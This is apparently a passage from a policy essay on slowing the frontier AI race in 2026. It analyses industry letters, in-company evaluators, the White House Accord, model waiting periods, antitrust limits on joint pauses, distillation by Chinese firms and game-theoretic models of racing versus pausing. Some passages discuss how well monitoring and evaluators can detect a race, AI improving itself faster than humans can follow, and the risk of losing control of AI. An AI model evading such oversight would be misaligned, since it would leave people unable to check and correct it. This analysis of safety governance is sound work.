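Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 letter, which asked for tools to slow AI development but not for a slowdown yet. He also quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's had signed. Elon Musk's xAI was missing, although Musk supported Amodei's call for pacing two months later.

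The letter is useful as the kind of talk Baliga and Sjöström studied. Before July, a company could suspect that its rivals would never consider slowing down. Afterwards it knew that many of their senior scientists wanted the option, and that the rivals themselves had publicly agreed. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

But endorsing this letter doesn't show that a company is willing to slow down, because a company that meant to race could endorse it too without giving anything up. The signatories also have modest plans. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the ones he had spoken to didn't want a pause. Dean Ball, a signatory who works at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*,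 quotes him as saying that most signatories he knows think the same.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He thinks security measures would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists complaints from the other side about virtue signalling and about AI companies asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The second complaint is fair if the danger is in the top range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader should slow down whatever its rivals do. In the middle range, one company can't bring about pacing unless its rival responds.

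State politicians have put the responsibility back on the companies. In a letter the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, the politicians who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to work together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei says some forms of coordination in the second step would need government support because they are legally difficult.

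The evaluators use their employee-like access to check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished products and how it trains its models. Fudenberg and Koh see this as a way to shorten the monitoring lag, because an evaluator could reveal progress long before a release.

Evaluators inside a company can help rivals slow down together only if they promptly tell those rivals something about the company's pace, which is a different job from verifying its safety practices. The arrangement is also one-sided for now. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI that Anthropic is holding back, which makes it safer for OpenAI to slow down. But Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI in return, so its own position improves only if OpenAI admits evaluators too.

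Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the law requires it and are backed by heavy fines. He cites a critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. These are strong objections to relying on METR to stop a dangerous project, but detecting a race takes less authority. If Anthropic threw its evaluators out, that would warn its rivals, as long as the evaluators were free to announce it. But an evaluator who wanted a job at Anthropic might keep quiet about subtler signs of a race.

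Amodei now wants a law requiring such access at every frontier company. The law would answer Karpf's point about enforcement and end the one-sidedness, but Congress hasn't passed it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, comes closest to an industry-wide arrangement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

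- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves room for laws later. President Trump called it "morally binding".

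The proposal's many layers hide a gap in how it would sustain pacing. The reports go to the company's own board, so competitors learn nothing from them unless the company publishes them, and the monitoring lag is no shorter than before. The meetings could help more than the audits, because executives who see each other regularly can at least ask what a rival's pause covers. But the proposal sets no limit on speed, so companies have no agreed pace to break.

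The signatories disagree with the administration about what the accord achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Under the terms, as Basu summarizes them, the companies should press ahead and police themselves.

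### How much would a speed limit slow things down?

Amodei's second essay proposes a waiting period that would fill part of this gap. A developer that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to stop AI from designing its own successors faster than people can follow.

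The AI Futures Project estimates that if the 60- to 90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in a model, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
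|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can recover most of the lost time. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

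Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

A waiting period is also hard to check from outside. Customers notice when a company releases a model early, but they can't see whether its engineers are already using it. A cap on computing power has a similar problem, because the same chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. Either rule would need evaluators inside every company it covered.

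### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is close to a conditional commitment, though "expect" leaves the company room to change its mind. The statement also leaves open who goes first. If every company makes the same offer and waits for the others, nobody slows down, even though every company has kept its word.

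Rivals could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

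A safety defence might fail even if a court was willing to weigh it. In 1978, engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI, because the harm it was meant to prevent would be catastrophic and would fall on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government promised not to.

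The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Intermediate |
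| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High |

Commitments, notification, inspection and penalties make a pause more reliable, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium may offer a partial way round this, because Section 1 requires an agreement and their firms never make one. Each slows down in response to what it has seen the other do. Felstead, following Anthropic, thinks that one company pausing alone would achieve little, but in the model it can achieve a lasting slowdown if the rival is willing and the monitoring lag is short. However, companies would probably need shared auditors to shorten the lag, which brings back some of the legal risk.

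Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, since developers who obey a law aren't conspiring. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain in their guidance how they would treat a safety pause. By June 2026, they had opened a public inquiry into such guidance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust law may also deter milder cooperation, such as joint testing.

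Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and think that safety talks can go ahead without one. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because companies could use it to cover ordinary collusion. A narrow exemption could let them share test results and the dates they start and stop training, but still forbid discussion of prices or customers.

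### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The oldest of these promises would end a race by merging two competitors' efforts. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

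If rivals believed OpenAI's promise, it would reduce the pressure on both sides. The leader could be more careful near the end of a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most dangerous corner-cutting. OpenAI would in effect be declaring low enmity, since it would be treating a careful rival's success as almost as good as its own.

The conditions on OpenAI's promise make it hard to believe. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify, and after years of competing with that rival, it is likely to say no. The promise also wouldn't take effect in a close race, where it would matter most. If OpenAI and two rivals each had a 30 percent chance of being first, neither rival would qualify. OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause.

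Keeping the promise would also be harder now than in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no products to sell. Antitrust regulators look for agreements between companies to stop competing. In September 2026, OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, who would expect it to use the money to beat its rivals.

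## Would a slower United States cede AI to China?

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. Even if they slowed down together, Chinese developers could carry on, and American politicians often give this as a reason not to slow down.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country can't have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had said that "China will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Johnson added that companies could slow down voluntarily. This is hard to reconcile with his warning, because a slowdown of the same size would help China equally whether companies chose it or Congress ordered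 it.

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps run the administration's AI policy, called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI, bigger than safety or job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter".

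Amodei wants a slower pace but shares the fear of ceding AI to China. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined" with authoritarianism, whatever its builders wanted (Clark (2025)). Johnson and Amodei therefore disagree less about China than about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

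### Ahead in what?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. A country could have the best models, the most users or the strongest armed forces, and having one doesn't guarantee the others.

American companies have the best models. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Amodei similarly estimated in November that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. But models now improve faster than they did, so a seven-month gap means a bigger difference in ability than it used to.

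The contest for users is closer. Chinese developers let anyone download and run many of their best models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers did. People who choose these models care about price and control as well as quality, so a few months' delay at the frontier would probably change few of their choices.

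A lead in models gives a country a military advantage only if it can turn the models into better weapons or decisions. According to a study of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI is rather unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and Bauschard complains that talk of an AI race neglects factories, energy, minerals and engineers. The exception would be AI capable enough to give its owner what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate every rival. Bessent's remark makes most sense if he has something like this in mind. There is least evidence for this kind of lead, since nobody has ever had one.

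The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a forecast that the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would equal 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures don't measure the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres.

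Anthropic cited the forecast in a policy paper and credits American export controls with helping to preserve the lead in computing power. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control. Anthropic would gain from tighter controls, but the forecast suggests that China would find it hard to replace American chips quickly.

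### How a follower keeps up

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. American officials attribute this to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

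In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

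A follower that learns from the leader's models will slow down when the leader does. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, both countries advance at the same speed, and the United States then halves its speed. The table shows the lead in months of progress at the original speed.

| Share of China's progress that comes from American progress | American lead after a year | China draws level after |
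|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 16 months |
| Half | 5 months | 32 months |
| All | 8 months | never |

The middle row may be too pessimistic about the last few months of the gap. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower can't easily use it to overtake the leader, because there is no stronger model left to copy. However, Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on sale, so an American slowdown might take a while to affect them.

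If half of China's progress comes from American models, speeding up also achieves less than it seems to. Doubling its speed for a year would give the United States an extra 12 months' worth of progress but extend its lead by only six months. Theft could reduce the gain further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies can't yet stop a well-resourced government from stealing the files that make up a model.

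If cutting off access to American models took away the half of China's progress that came from them, and China found no substitute, the United States could halve its own speed without losing any of its lead. This is the appeal of combining a slower pace at home with limits on what China can buy or copy, as Amodei proposes to do with chips. But access is hard to cut off. Chhabra says that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if they were majority-owned by Chinese entities. If the security agencies are right, Chinese developers were still distilling American models on a huge scale a year later.

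A slower United States might also affect how hard Chinese developers try. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him soon at his own speciality. Liu writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would develop anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one employee, but his reasoning mirrors the American argument that slowing down would cede AI to China, and each side considers the other careless.

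### When would a country pause out of self-interest?

Roussel and colleagues calculate when a country would pause its work on superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. In their model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. If either country loses control of its AI, both lose C. Based on surveys of experts, the researchers set the chance of losing control at 15 percent for a country that wins by racing, and at zero for one that wins after pausing.

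If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater the uncertainty, the less a lead is worth. A country that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can therefore pause and still be 0.05 ahead of a racing follower.

Take that lead of 0.2, with σ at 0.1 and W at 1, and suppose that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, so C is 2. The formulas give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

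| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing and the follower by racing, whatever the other does, so the leader pauses alone. Compared with a race between the two, this lowers the leader's chance of finishing first from 88 to 62 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent. The leader cedes ground to its rival but still judges itself better off.

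The result depends on the size of the lead and on how bad a loss of control would be. With W and σ unchanged, the outcomes for different values of C are:

| Lead | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

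The fourth column is a stag hunt. The stag hunt disappears when the lead is 0.2, because the leader can then pause without trusting the follower to do the same. The follower also pauses once C is above 3.6, since a small chance of overtaking the leader is no longer worth the danger of winning recklessly.

A less valuable prize makes pausing more attractive. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would pause once C passed 0.6, and the follower would pause once C passed 2.2. Doubling σ has a similar effect because it makes a sprint less likely to decide the race.

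Bessent in effect thinks W is close to 1 and C is small, and a country with those beliefs should race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are probably rising. They cite opinion polls, warnings from AI researchers, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. But most of the polls are of Americans, and none of this evidence shows that leaders in Washington or Beijing put C above the thresholds in the table.

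The model also makes pausing look more attractive than it might be in practice. In the model, a pause removes all the danger, lowers capability by only 0.15 and leaves the country able to win. A real moratorium could last for years and still not make superintelligence completely safe. If pausing put a country further behind, C would have to be higher before either country chose to pause.

### The strongest case for racing

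Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to build AGI. They say the case for racing assumes that developers can build AGI soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that another country is racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing add that a faster pace brings cures and economic growth sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work. They also argue that a lead of a few months could grow very quickly if AI begins to improve itself.

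Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that only a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" some of it at the most dangerous moment by stopping to do extra safety work. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports his argument. When everyone's capability is public, the leader in the model takes more risks as its lead shrinks.

In reply, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. Each row below shows a country's payoffs in the four possible outcomes.

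| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The paper lowers the payoff when both countries race because a race leaves less time for safety work. If developers advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Laws and treaties take time too, and better AI can't speed them up much. The paper lowers the payoff for racing alone because a country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got there. It raises the payoff for holding back together because countries that cooperate can share safety research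 and are less likely to go to war.

The final row is a stag hunt, and the argument depends almost entirely on the step from the third row to that one. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A reader who accepts the claims about the dangers of a race, but doubts that Washington and Beijing can cooperate, still has a reason to favor racing. With the numbers in the last row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any country is certain to.

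In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a direct reply to Aschenbrenner, the same two philosophers and a third author (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argue that a race to superintelligence exposes the United States to three dangers: it might lose the race, it might provoke a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not attack first and that the United States could coerce it without excessive losses. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead to make AI safe, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. An American monopoly could even help a dictator take power in the United States.

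The objection about how the lead would be used seems the strongest, because a lead improves safety only if someone uses it to slow down. American companies have started to do this, but so far only for weeks. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's delay add up to less than three months, and they overlap with normal work.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. Many of those people work in the technology industry, which would benefit from the policies the story supports, much as the Air Force stood to gain from claims of a missile gap. The United States has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200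 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed its survival depended on staying ahead.

On the other side, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Wu speaks for a company, not the government, but public statements are also a poor guide to what a government does in secret.

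Whether China is racing matters less if the United States halts completely than if it slows down modestly. After a halt, China could overtake the United States within a year or two by continuing at its present speed, given a gap of seven or eight months. After a modest slowdown, the United States would lose its lead quickly only if China sped up or already depended very little on American models.

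### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold formal talks on governing AI. Seth reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these steps limits how capable AI may become or how fast.

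Bessent says China is willing to talk only because the United States is ahead, and concludes that the United States has to stay ahead. The first claim is plausible, since a limit that stops both countries from advancing benefits the follower more than the leader. But a country that always speeds up to protect its bargaining position can never use that position to negotiate a limit.

When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, they agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at the time because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent described a wider dialogue on superintelligence, in which the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in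 charge of them. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The alert channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But neither country would learn from it how fast the other is advancing, so it does little to make a slowdown safer. Shared testing methods may prove more useful, because two governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous level of ability until they measure ability in the same way.

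Rendall and colleagues also propose that the United States publish what it learns about controlling AI, without waiting for an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted the other to lose control of its warheads. The United States and China should likewise want to keep each other from losing control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because a technique that makes an AI model more reliable can also make it more useful to a rival.

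### What inspectors would need to see

A limit on AI development would require the United States and China to know where each other's large groups of chips are, what they are used for, and whether any are hidden. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think large data centres are relatively easy to monitor. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so sales records could show where most of those chips went, although smuggling has already left gaps in the records. Finding out what the chips are used for is harder and would probably require access to the site or to the chips themselves, which could expose commercial or military secrets.

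Counting chips would also work only for a limited time. As developers find more efficient methods, they will need less hardware to build a given model, and eventually ordinary equipment might be enough. An agreement would have to keep tightening its limits or be replaced.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 relying on threats instead, with each country ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, using cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they aren't sure it is wise. Bad intelligence could lead a country to bomb the wrong data centre in a rival country that has nuclear weapons.

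Inspections of a joint pause in AI development have to be fast as well as accurate, and how fast depends partly on the American lead. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead when both countries stop. If China cheated at its previous speed, it would need eight months to catch up, so the United States would still be five months ahead if inspectors caught the cheating after three. If the United States cheated for three months, its lead would grow to 11 months. The country behind would therefore have more to lose from weak inspections than the leader.
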